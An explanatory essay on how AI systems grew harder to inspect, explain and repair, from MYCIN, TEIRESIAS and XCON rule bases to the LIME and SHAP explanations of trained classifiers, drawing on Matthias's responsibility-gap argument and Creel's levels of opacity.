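# How AI systems became harder to read, explain and correct as learning replaced written rules

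## Four ways of building an AI system, and who writes its behaviour

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that does work normally requiring human intelligence, such as diagnosing a fault, recognising a face or answering a question. People wrote the knowledge in many early systems by hand, as rules. Most current systems acquire it from data. Developers supply many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit them. This has greatly extended what machines can do, but it has also changed how people find out why a system went wrong, correct it, and decide who is responsible for the damage.

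In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described four families of AI system and argued that programmers give up more control with each, until nobody can fairly be blamed for some harms. His argument depends on how these systems work, so a small example of each is useful.

### A rule, a neuron, a maze and an agent

A rule-based program (Matthias calls it a symbolic system) stores its knowledge as explicit if-then statements. A program for diagnosing cars might contain the rule "if the engine turns over and fuel is reaching it, suspect the spark plugs." Another rule might say that fuel is reaching the engine if there is fuel in the tank and in the carburettor. The program chains such rules together until it reaches a diagnosis. A person wrote every rule, and a mechanic who had never programmed could read one and object to it.

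A neural network has no such lines. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight and passes the results through a function to get an output. In the perceptron, a simple design from 1958, the output is 1 if the weighted total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and a threshold of 1.5:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 1.5, otherwise 0

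With both weights at 1, the neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With both weights at 2, a single input of 1 is enough, so it computes "or". The program text is the same in both cases, and only the two weights differ.

Training sets those numbers. Suppose the trainer wants the neuron to compute "or" and begins with both weights at 1. The example (1, 0) should give 1, but the total falls short of the threshold and the neuron gives 0. The training procedure raises the weight on the active input by a small step, say 0.5, and tries again. After two steps that weight is 2 and the answer is right. The procedure then raises the other weight in the same way, using the example (0, 1).

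Large modern networks have billions of weights, arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network, in which the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The network learns these features during training, without developers coding them. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

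Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that needs no list of correct answers. The system tries something, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of today's language models generally use it before release, as one of the later training steps, after the model has learned from text. Matthias, by contrast, had in mind a machine that keeps learning by reward while it is in use.

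Matthias illustrates evolutionary search with a route through a maze, written as a string of left and right turns. The computer starts with a large population of random strings and tries them all. It discards those that keep hitting walls or going in circles, and breeds new strings from the ones that get furthest, often by crossover, which joins part of one parent to part of another. If the right route is R L L R L, one parent might be R L L L R, which has the first three turns right, and the other L R R R L, which has the last two right. Joining those two pieces produces the right route. Over many generations the population tends to improve, though the route it arrives at need not be the shortest. Genetic programming applies the same process to computer programs, so the result is a program that no person wrote.

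Finally, an agent is a system that takes a series of actions in a digital or physical environment without a person approving each one. Matthias's examples include search engine crawlers, which index web pages, and computer-driven vacuum cleaners. A typical agent in 2026 is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, and a user gives it a goal in ordinary language. A system counts as an agent because of what it is free to do, however its behaviour was produced. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, could run on rules, a trained network or a mixture of the two.

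### From coder to creator

Matthias compares all of these with an ordinary program in a language such as C. Its programmer is a coder, who has typed every statement the machine will execute. Inspecting the machine's memory at any moment shows exactly what the program is, and changing the program means adding, removing or replacing particular statements. The programmer can explain how the algorithm works, and an observer can follow the explanation and check it. On this view, every error is the programmer's, and the programmer can always identify, isolate and fix it.

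Programmers begin to lose control with logic-based languages and expert systems. The programmer writes facts and rules, but a separate piece of software searches through them for deductions, in an order the programmer may not know. In the language Prolog, as Robert Kowalski's *Logic Programming* describes, the search tries procedures one at a time in their written order, follows each as deep as it will go, and backtracks when it fails. The hope is that the programmer need only specify the problem and the relevant knowledge, and the computer will determine how to use it. Kowalski calls this an ideal that works where the knowledge has a particularly simple form and fails in many other cases. Matthias is not much troubled by the loss of control, reasoning that as long as the facts and rules are there as symbols, someone can check them and correct them if need be.

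A neural network has a matrix of weights in place of symbols. The trainer can present test patterns and observe the output, but according to Matthias cannot look at the information inside the network or, more importantly, see what information is missing. A mechanic reading a list of rules may notice that it contains nothing about the starter motor, but nobody will find a gap in a network's information unless they happen to test for it. Matthias compares this with the way we infer other people's knowledge from examinations and conversation because we cannot look into their heads. He also points out that trainers can teach a network distinctions that they could not write down as an algorithm, such as those needed to read distorted printed characters.

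In reinforcement learning, as Matthias describes it, a system keeps training while it is in use. His example is learning software that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor office tower. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the system should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and when the conference ends it must unlearn this. It does both by trial and error, so it cannot work unless its maker permits mistakes, and some passengers will have a bad wait while it adjusts. The network also keeps changing, so even thorough test results may soon be out of date. A mathematician might prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but the proof would not rule out mistakes along the way.

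Genetic programming puts a layer of machine-written code between the designer and the product. The designers of a neural network still choose its architecture and decide what its inputs and outputs mean, and the designers of the maze search at least choose the alphabet and know that "L" means a left turn. Matthias argues that in genetic programming the designer loses "even this minimal amount of control".

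An agent works away from its maker, who cannot observe it and may not hear of a fault until long afterwards. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films each stretch of ground it crosses and stores the picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When it meets similar-looking ground, it uses the stored estimate to decide whether to go around it. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written. The vehicle steered by records it had gathered after landing, which were not part of the program it was launched with.

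Matthias describes a steady progression in which the programmer's role changes "from coder to creator of software organisms". As the maker's influence shrinks, the people and situations a machine meets increasingly shape what it does. He returned to the idea in a book chapter, *From coder to creator* (2009), where he stressed that such machines are also hard to supervise in real time because they have wider senses, faster processing and better memory than their human supervisors.

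### What "control" covers

Matthias uses the word "control" for everything the coder had and the creator lacks, but his description of the coder contains at least five different abilities. The coder could read the stored program, explain why it gave a particular output, locate the cause of an error, repair the error without breaking something that used to work, and predict what the machine would do next. His argument about blame depends mainly on prediction, since he holds that the maker of a learning machine cannot in principle predict its behaviour.

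A person can have one of these abilities without the others. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel (2020) considers someone who has an image and all the current weights of a fairly small network. That person could laboriously work through the arithmetic neuron by neuron and predict the network's answer before the network gave it. This would not explain the answer, because the arithmetic does not show why the network succeeds or how much each neuron contributed. A developer can also repair a mistake without locating its cause, by retraining the network on fresh examples until the mistake stops.

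Prediction is a matter of degree. Matthias gives the hypothetical example of knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He sets such knowledge aside because it does not guarantee that a particular passenger will not be stranded. But an engineer deciding whether to install the system might reasonably care a great deal about it.

At the agent stage, it also matters whether a person can step in, which none of the five abilities covers. Bengio and colleagues include this in their definition of control, which covers adjusting or halting a system that acts in unwanted ways. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) illustrates this with an image-recognition system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who must decide what happens next can look at the footage, see that there is no weapon,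 and do nothing. If the same network, just as hard to read, is part of a weapon that selects and engages its own targets, the same mistake may kill someone.

### Opacity

Transparency is the degree to which a person can find out what a system contains, why it gave an output, and what to change to get a different output. Opacity is the lack of transparency, and it always depends on the person and the question. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of the elements that matter for understanding it. A program may therefore be opaque to a judge but transparent to its author, or opaque to its author one week and clear the next.

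Jenna Burrell, writing in 2016, distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms: a company or state may keep the workings secret, the people affected may lack the skill to read code, or the system may be too large and complex for even skilled readers with full access to understand. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which builds a longer list for AI governance, adopts Burrell's reason for separating them, which is that different sources call for different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's lack of skill, but neither makes a system with a billion weights easier to understand.

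Wood and Rebera distinguish two forms of this last difficulty. Some systems are opaque only in practice. A competent engineer could understand them given enough time, but they have too many connections to examine, or a new version replaces the model before anyone has finished. Wood and Rebera regard other systems as opaque in principle, such as one that rewrites its own program while running, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code was active.

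Creel considers only opacity that skilled people face, not opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training, and divides what these people may want to know into three levels.

The highest level is the algorithm, the procedure that, in broad logical terms, turns inputs into outputs. Genetic programming can make the algorithm obscure, since evolved programs are often long and unintuitive. Programs written by people can become obscure too. Over the years, scientists add new parts to climate models, along with local patches that have no theoretical basis but keep the model running. These patches can change what the model computes even when its overall design looks tidy.

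The next level down is the code that implements the algorithm. Cosmologists once ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and compared the results. Although everyone understood the algorithm, the comparison uncovered coding errors that their field had not known about.

Creel's remaining level is the particular run, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its measurements, and reading the program won't reveal the error. Data can also cause errors. A program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending may treat prior arrests as evidence in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race. To find that fault, an investigator has to know how the data were collected.

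Understanding a system at one level does not guarantee understanding it at another. This is especially clear in machine learning, which involves both a training algorithm and the algorithm that training produces. Developers know the training algorithm well because they wrote it. After a failure, an investigator usually needs to understand the algorithm it produced, and having every weight on file does not provide that understanding. Creel's scheme is still in use. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) applies it to PRIMO, a method for reconstructing pictures of black holes.

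### The claim to test

Matthias's account implies that transparency falls at every stage, and these distinctions make that claim testable. Someone investigating a failure should find it harder to read the system, explain its output, locate the error and repair it at each step from the rule-based program to the trained network, to the network that keeps learning in use, and then to the evolved program and the agent.

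A looser version of this view is still common. Wood and Rebera describe symbolic systems as generally transparent and large learned models as opaque, but they allow that a small learned model may be transparent, so size could explain the opacity instead of the method of construction. Matthias's steady progression requires a decline at each step and in each task, not just a contrast between the two ends. A single task that becomes easier from one stage to the next would count against it.

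## Tracing and repairing errors in rule-based programs

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a rule-based program that advised doctors on serious infections. A doctor typed answers to questions about a patient, and MYCIN printed a list of the organisms probably responsible and a recommended treatment. The rules came from specialists in infectious disease. In Rule 009, for instance, a spherical shape and a negative result with the Gram stain, a laboratory dye, count as strong evidence that a bacterium is Neisseria.

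MYCIN is a favourable case for Matthias's view that people can check and correct symbolic rules, because its builders designed it to display its reasoning and wrote a separate tool for debugging it. They also published long accounts of what these facilities could not do.

The displays began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who developed the early version of MYCIN, added a command that showed the rule the program was trying, written in the LISP programming language. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group then realised that doctors might find the same display useful in English. Almost ten years later, the project surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for accepting a consultation program.

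### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN uses backward chaining, working from the question it has to answer back to the facts. Suppose the goal is to identify the organism causing a patient's meningitis. The inference engine, the part of the program that applies the rules, collects every rule whose conclusion bears on that goal. It takes one of them and checks its conditions in order. If the program does not yet have the information to settle a condition, finding that information becomes a new goal. The engine works on this goal in the same way, by applying further rules or prompting the doctor for an answer, and then returns to the rule it had left.

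The engine searches exhaustively. When a rule requires that the infection be meningitis, the engine tries all the rules about what the infection might be, not only those that conclude meningitis. Throughout the consultation, it records each goal and rule it tries in a history tree, along with the condition at which any rule failed.

### Asking WHY

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a consultation about a patient called J. Smith. Question 23 is whether Smith is a "compromised host", a person with weakened defences against infection. The doctor, who may not see how this matters, types WHY.

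The program displays Rule 343: if Smith is not a compromised host, then Smith is definitely not immunosuppressed. The doctor types WHY again and gets Rule 395, by which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune response. A third WHY brings up Rule 543, which has four conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
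3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four hold, there is evidence for E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) and Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1). The display separates the three conditions MYCIN has already established from the fourth, which is not yet settled. The doctor has typed one word three times to trace an obscure question to the bacteria it could help identify.

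The doctor answers no to question 23. Under MYCIN's rules, this means Smith is not immunosuppressed and has not received steroids, so Rule 543 fails. After the consultation, the doctor can ask whether the program considered steroids. It replies that Rule 543 could have used this fact, but Rule 395 had already made the fourth condition of Rule 543 false. MYCIN therefore never asked about steroids directly. If Smith was taking them, the investigator needs to check only the answer to question 23 and the two rules MYCIN used to draw conclusions from it.

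*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes a companion command, HOW, which traces an established fact to its origin. In the paper's example, one fact about an organism came from Rule 027, while another came from the doctor's reply to question 11. The command therefore helps to show whether an error came from a rule or from an answer the doctor gave.

These explanations are highly faithful, meaning that they closely match the computation that produced the output. Every rule is built from a library of about sixty components, each with a template for turning it into English, so the sentence on the screen is a translation of the statement the machine executed. Explanations of the search are less reliable. Programmers wrote their own understanding of the inference engine into the routines that answer questions, and these routines do not read the engine's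 code. If someone later changed the engine without updating the routines, the explanations could be wrong.

### Adding up the evidence

The numbers attached to the organisms are certainty factors, which indicate how strongly to believe a rule's conclusion if its conditions are definitely true. A factor of 1 means certainty.

Often several rules support the same conclusion. Rule 535 shares its first three conditions with Rule 543, but then requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. It gives E. coli 0.2. An adult alcoholic who is taking steroids may satisfy both rules, and MYCIN combines two supporting factors, a and b, like this:

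combined factor = a + b × (1 − a)

0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52

The first rule leaves a gap of 0.6 below certainty, and the second closes a fifth of that gap, bringing the total to 0.52. The order of the rules does not affect the result, and the total cannot exceed 1. If the patient's white blood cell count is very low, a further rule gives E. coli 0.75, and the total becomes 0.52 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.88.

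Anyone can redo this sum by hand, but the numbers are harder to interpret. Clancey explains that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mix probability with costs and benefits, so they also reflect how important it is to consider an organism when choosing treatment. A specialist might give a dangerous organism a higher number because missing it would be disastrous. The 0.4 in Rule 543 therefore does not mean that 40% of such patients have E. coli, and counting cases would not be enough to determine whether it is right.

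The total also depends on other rules that someone writing one rule may not have in mind. A specialist who adds another rule pointing to E. coli raises the total for every patient who meets its conditions, including patients whose old total was about right.

### A debugging session

Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS to let medical experts who could not program find and repair MYCIN's mistakes. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints a session from December 1975.

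MYCIN has diagnosed a bacterial infection of the blood and listed two likely organisms, E. coli and Pseudomonas aeruginosa. The expert thinks the list should leave out Pseudomonas and include Klebsiella pneumoniae and a kind of Proteus. The expert chooses guided debugging, and TEIRESIAS starts with Pseudomonas.

It displays the rule responsible, Rule 184, which gives weak evidence (0.3) for Pseudomonas if the organism is a Gram-negative rod of unknown category that can grow with or without oxygen. The expert accepts the rule but thinks it should not have applied to this patient, because MYCIN should have identified the organism's category as Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

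TEIRESIAS then looks for why MYCIN failed to establish the category. It displays two rules that could have done so and marks the condition at which each one failed. Rule 116 applies only when the Gram stain result is unknown, and here the result was available. Rule 050 applies only when the patient caught the infection in hospital, and this patient did not. The expert considers both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied, so a rule must be missing.

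The expert types in a rule: if the patient has this type of blood infection and the sample comes from a normally sterile site, there is evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS converts the rule into LISP and then back into English for the expert to approve. Its first attempt has four conditions instead of two, and the expert corrects it with a simple editor.

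Next, TEIRESIAS compares the new rule with the older rules about category. Older rules that mention the infection and the site of the sample usually also mention where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS offers to add a condition about the point of entry. When the expert agrees, it fills in the digestive tract, which was the answer for this patient.

TEIRESIAS stores the result as Rule 383, with its author, its date and the expert's reason for adding it, and runs the consultation again. MYCIN can now work out the category, so Rule 184 no longer applies and MYCIN drops Pseudomonas from its conclusions. Another rule, which had failed because it needed the category, now succeeds and adds the two missing organisms, so the new rule has corrected three mistakes.

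The demonstration is impressive, but Davis had planted the fault by deleting one of MYCIN's existing rules, chosen because its absence would show off many of TEIRESIAS's features. He thought the method suited the later stages of building a program, when a mistake may come from one or two missing rules, and would be less useful while the program still lacked large parts of the subject. The method also assumes that the inference engine is sound. As a last resort, the expert can report that the answer is wrong even though every step looks right.

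Running the case again tests the correction on only one patient. It cannot show whether the program now fails on other patients it previously handled correctly, which is called a regression. The added condition about the digestive tract guarantees that Rule 383 works for the current patient, but Davis admits that the right condition might be more general, so a patient whose infection began elsewhere might still get the old wrong answer.

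Davis had "considered only briefly" how to determine a new rule's effect on the rest of the knowledge base. This was difficult partly because certainty factors make contradictions hard to define. If one rule gives E. coli a certainty factor of 0.4 and another gives it 0.2, the rules may be two pieces of evidence, so a program checking for conflicts has no clear test to apply.

### What a rule leaves out

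In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls joining the MYCIN project in 1975 and encountering a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under seven. Clancey understood all the words but could not see why the rule was correct.

The reason is that tetracycline accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained none of this information. Typing WHY showed only which rule needed the requested fact and what that rule would establish. Typing it again showed the goal that the rule served, but repeating the command would never produce the medical reason.

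A doctor who knows that tetracycline is normally withheld from children because it stains their teeth can also tell when to prescribe it anyway, such as when the infection may kill the child and tetracycline would cure it. Clancey gives another example, from an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. The fungus responsible normally infected people who had been to the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients had not been there, and freak winds had carried the fungus to them. A specialist who understood how the disease spreads could explain these cases, whereas MYCIN had only the associations in its rules.

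The experts often could not write down the reasons for their rules. When the project's researchers asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously took. Clancey wrote a program that added some of the missing medical reasons. It related each of the forty rules for bacterial meningitis to a stage in the usual course of an infection, such as the organism entering the body or travelling to the site of infection. For the rule about alcoholics, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. Someone had to supply these justifications separately from the rules that made the diagnosis.

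The rules also hid MYCIN's strategy. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 just before it checks whether the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition is there only to stop the program from asking about a small child's drinking, but a reader might take it as evidence about the bacterium. Rule 543 establishes that the infection is meningitis before checking whether it is bacterial. This order follows a sensible plan of going from the general to the particular, but nothing in MYCIN states the plan, so the program cannot explain it.

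MYCIN asked some of its questions in an order that had no medical basis. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when people had entered the rules. A student who watched the program ask about alcoholism before steroids would find no diagnostic reason for that order.

Clancey (1982) reports in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* that people other than the original authors found the rules difficult to modify. One rule divides readings of protein in the fluid around the brain into five ranges and gives several certainty factors for each, for and against bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infection. A specialist could summarise most of it by saying that a low reading suggests a virus and a high one suggests one of the other three. But a doctor who saw only the numbers would struggle to know which one to change, or what else to change with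 it.

Clancey and others reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept strategy separate from medical facts. They needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules were for. Terms had also drifted in meaning. "Significance" had come to cover both evidence of infection and a culture free of contamination, because authors had used it for whichever they needed. MYCIN still gave good advice, since its performance did not depend on the term having one clear meaning.

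Davis had seen the same problem when experts on the project occasionally came across an old rule and were astonished that anyone had written it. TEIRESIAS therefore requires a reason for every change. In the demonstration, the reason given for Rule 383 is that MYCIN had failed to conclude the category and that Rule 184 had then given a wrong identity. This describes the fault the rule was meant to fix but gives no medical grounds for believing the rule. By 1993 Clancey had come to value such records. He thought a useful rationale describes how the previous version fell short in use, because people keep revising what a program is for.

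### XCON and its thousands of rules

MYCIN was a research project, whereas Digital Equipment Corporation had to maintain a rule-based program in daily commercial use. Digital made computers and let customers choose the components one by one, so most of the systems it sold were unique. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out how the parts fitted together. After Digital failed to automate this with conventional programs, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a rule-based program for the job, first called R1 and later XCON.

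XCON worked forward from a description of the partly configured computer rather than backward from a goal. On each cycle it compared all its rules with the description, chose one that matched, and let that rule change the description. When two rules matched and one was a special case of the other, it generally chose the more specific one. Suppose one rule deals with any disk drive and another with a disk drive that has no cabinet space. The second takes over whenever space has run out, although the first contains no exception for that case.

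This made the program easy to extend, because someone adding a rule for an unusual case could leave the general rule alone. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* (1981) that adding two large capabilities required virtually no change to the existing rules. But it also meant that a maintainer could understand every word of the disk-drive rule and still not know when it would apply, because that depended on which more specific rules the program contained.

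McDermott gives rule counts for the first two years. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports the program's size after seven years.

| Date | Rules | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Demonstration version, able to configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | After five months of correction by Digital's experts |
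| June 1980 | about 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | about 850 | After new capabilities and further corrections |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

The first tripling of the rules surprised McDermott. The original 250 covered the basic task, and special situations needed another 500. The experts supplied most of this added knowledge only when they looked at the program's mistakes. For two parts of the task, they had mistakenly sworn that they had already told McDermott everything relevant.

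In late 1979, six experts spent two months checking XCON's work on fifty recent orders. They found twelve mistakes, all easy to fix, and recommended XCON for regular use. Between May and December 1980, however, the factories sent in problem reports on about 40% of orders, though many people had expected XCON to get at least 90% right. McDermott's explanation is that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of possible orders.

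An engineer sorted the reports by cause into five fairly even groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of components, mistakes in typing in the order, and complaints about correct configurations. Wrong or missing rules therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the reports, or roughly one order in six. Digital could establish this because it had a form for reporting faults and staff to investigate them, whereas the British Post Office denied in court that its conventional accounting software, Horizon, was at fault.

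The reader of a list of rules can sometimes see what information is missing from it, but Digital's experts did not notice the gaps in XCON until orders came out wrong. The contrast with neural networks is therefore less clear than Matthias suggested when he argued that the trainer of a network cannot see what information is missing from it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) make the related point in *Expert Systems*, using MYCIN as their example, that the explicit knowledge in such programs often does not include its own limits.

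Davis had TEIRESIAS rank topics by the number and strength of their rules, so that an expert could see where MYCIN looked weak. It could report, for instance, that only two rules identified the bacterium enterococcus. But Davis recognised that three or four rules may cover one subject completely while a hundred are too few for another, and that the rules themselves do not show how many a subject needs.

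Four people rewrote XCON in early 1980, which took about four person-months of work. They removed around 300 rules and added about 50. Half of the removed rules had become unnecessary, either because they were redundant or because one general rule could replace several. McDermott concluded that such a program has to grow piece by piece, because the experts' knowledge emerges that way, and that this growth is likely to leave it convoluted and harder to understand. He expected XCON to need more than one rewrite.

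By 1987 XCON still performed well, but Soloway and colleagues report that it was getting harder to change. If half of its 6,200 rules changed each year, the maintainers had to handle about sixty a week. Some of this work presumably came from new products, since each line of computers had its own constraints. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and rewrote XCON in it to make maintenance easier.

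The Hubble Space Telescope project had a similar problem with a rule-based program that turned astronomers' proposals into detailed observing requirements. The original developer had handed the program over, and its rules depended on one another, a problem known as coupling. Rosenthal and co-workers proposed dividing the rules into groups so that a newcomer would need to understand as little as possible before changing a rule.

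Matthias was therefore right about part of the investigator's job. Explicit rules make it easy to read each statement in a program and to trace an output back to the rules and answers behind it. But they do not include the reasons for believing a rule, and they give little help in predicting how a new rule will interact with thousands of others. Matthias expected symbols to make checking and repair possible, but these weaknesses were serious obstacles to both long before trained networks replaced the rules.

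### Chess trees that players could not follow

MYCIN and XCON may have been hard to understand because people had patched them for years. Work on chess endgames around 1980 tested whether a cleaner procedure would produce cleaner rules. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, challenged Ross Quinlan to find a way of telling, from features of the position alone, whether the side with a king and knight would lose to a king and rook within a fixed number of moves. Quinlan developed ID3 in response, a program that learns decision trees from examples.

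A decision tree is a branching series of questions. ID3 takes a collection of positions with known outcomes and picks the question that best separates the lost positions from the rest. It repeats this within each resulting group until all the positions in a group have the same outcome. Each path through the finished tree amounts to an if-then rule, so the tree is as explicit as MYCIN's rules. The endgame was also small enough for a computer to work out every position, so Quinlan could check every answer.

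The trees were correct, but chess experts could not understand them. ID3 chose each question by how well it divided the examples, without regard to the ideas players use, such as a trapped knight or an exposed king. A player could go through a tree one question at a time and reach the right answer without learning why the position was lost.

Michie considered this a serious defect and argued that machine-learned knowledge should be in a form that people can understand and use. In 1988 he set out three standards for machine learning. A program meets the weak standard if it improves its performance by learning from data. It meets the strong standard if it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, and the ultra-strong standard if people can put those symbols to practical use. A correct decision tree that people cannot understand meets the strong standard but not the ultra-strong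 one.

Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett, who also worked with Michie, found a partial solution called structured induction. A chess expert first divides the problem into smaller ones that make sense to a player, and the learning program then produces a small tree for each. They applied the method to the ending of king and pawn against king, and Shapiro later used it for a harder ending with a pawn against a rook. Experts could follow the small trees because a person had decided beforehand what each one was about. Designers of modern readable models still have to decide how much structure people should supply.

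## Explaining a single decision of a trained network

When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN displayed the rule it was applying. A trained network also leaves a full record of how it reached an answer, but the record consists of multiplications and additions, perhaps billions, and Creel pointed out that following the arithmetic does not explain the answer. Someone who wants to know why a network refused a loan therefore usually turns to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. MYCIN's displays translated the statements the machine had executed, but a post-hoc explanation may not match the network's computation, so somebody has to test whether it does.

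Attribution methods explain a decision by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. If the network is a language model, an investigator can also read the reasoning it wrote before answering, or ask it to explain its answer.

### The wolf in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced an attribution method called LIME, which needs no access to the weights. Given a photograph, LIME divides it into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs every copy through the network, notes the score for "wolf", and fits a simple formula to the results:

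score ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Here z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and so on for the other patches. Copies that closely resemble the original count for more in the fit. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. The formula would describe the whole network poorly, but it only has to approximate the network's behaviour on images similar to one photograph.

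To test whether this helps people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained a simple classifier on features from Google's Inception image network, using twenty photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty new photographs, it labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

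They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were right, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which patches LIME had picked out, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

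The experiment is useful because the fault was deliberate. The researchers knew what the classifier relied on, so they could check that the explanation pointed to it. Later accounts often present the fault as an accident. *Transparency and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published by the operations research society INFORMS, says that many of the wolf pictures happened to contain snow. The students got a second look at the same pictures, and without a comparison group it is hard to say how much that helped them. Snow is also an easy fault to display, because it fills patches that LIME can grey out. If a classifier labelled photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no patch would be responsible and LIME could not show the reason.

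Ribeiro and colleagues also found a fault that nobody had planted. They examined a text classifier, not a neural network, that sorted internet posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It got 94% of unseen posts right, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier got only 57.3% right on websites about the same two subjects. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored 69.0% on the websites but only 88.6% on the posts, so a developer comparing the usual test scores would have chosen the version that did worse on the websites. People with no background in machine learning generally chose the version that did better there when they could compare explanations.

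### Sharing out the credit

LIME's weights depend on choices its designers made by judgement, such as how quickly a copy loses influence as it becomes less like the original. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a more principled rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they earn together. Their method, SHAP, treats the inputs as the players and the network's score as their earnings. It adds the inputs one at a time, credits each with the change it makes to the score, and averages each input's credit over every possible order. This average is the input's Shapley value.

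Suppose a network scores loan applications by whether the applicant has a steady job (A) and whether they have savings (B). The table compares it with a network that follows a different rule.

| Facts known | Interacting network | Additive network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 20 |
| B only | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |
| **Credit to A** | **20** | **20** |
| **Credit to B** | **30** | **30** |

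In the interacting network, if A comes first it adds 10 and B then adds 40. If B comes first it adds 20 and A then adds 30. A's credit is therefore (10 + 30) / 2 = 20, and B's is (40 + 20) / 2 = 30. With more inputs, the general formula is:

credit to i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so in practice programs estimate the sum from a sample.

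Lundberg and Lee showed that, of the methods that explain a model's score as a sum of credits to its inputs, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The credits must add up to the score, an absent input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present.

These are reasonable conditions for dividing money, but they do not make the credits a description of the network. The additive network always gives 20 points for a job and 30 for savings, while the interacting network gives 20 extra points for having both. Suppose the lender approves any score of 25 or more, and the applicant loses the job. The additive network's score falls to 30 and the lender still approves the loan, but the interacting network's score falls to 20 and the lender refuses it. Nobody could have predicted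 this difference from the credits, because they are identical for the two networks.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme case. If a model multiplies several independent inputs together and each averages zero, every input gets the same credit, even when one is far larger than the rest.

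The credits also depend on what the investigator counts as an input. Suppose the loan data include a third fact, C, that always matches B. In versions of the method that account for such correlations, adding C to the list of inputs raises A's credit from 20 to 23.3 and cuts B's from 30 to 13.3, although the network's answers do not change. If B were the applicant's sex and C a seemingly harmless fact that matched it, an auditor who listed C and one who did not could report quite different figures for the influence of sex on the same decision.

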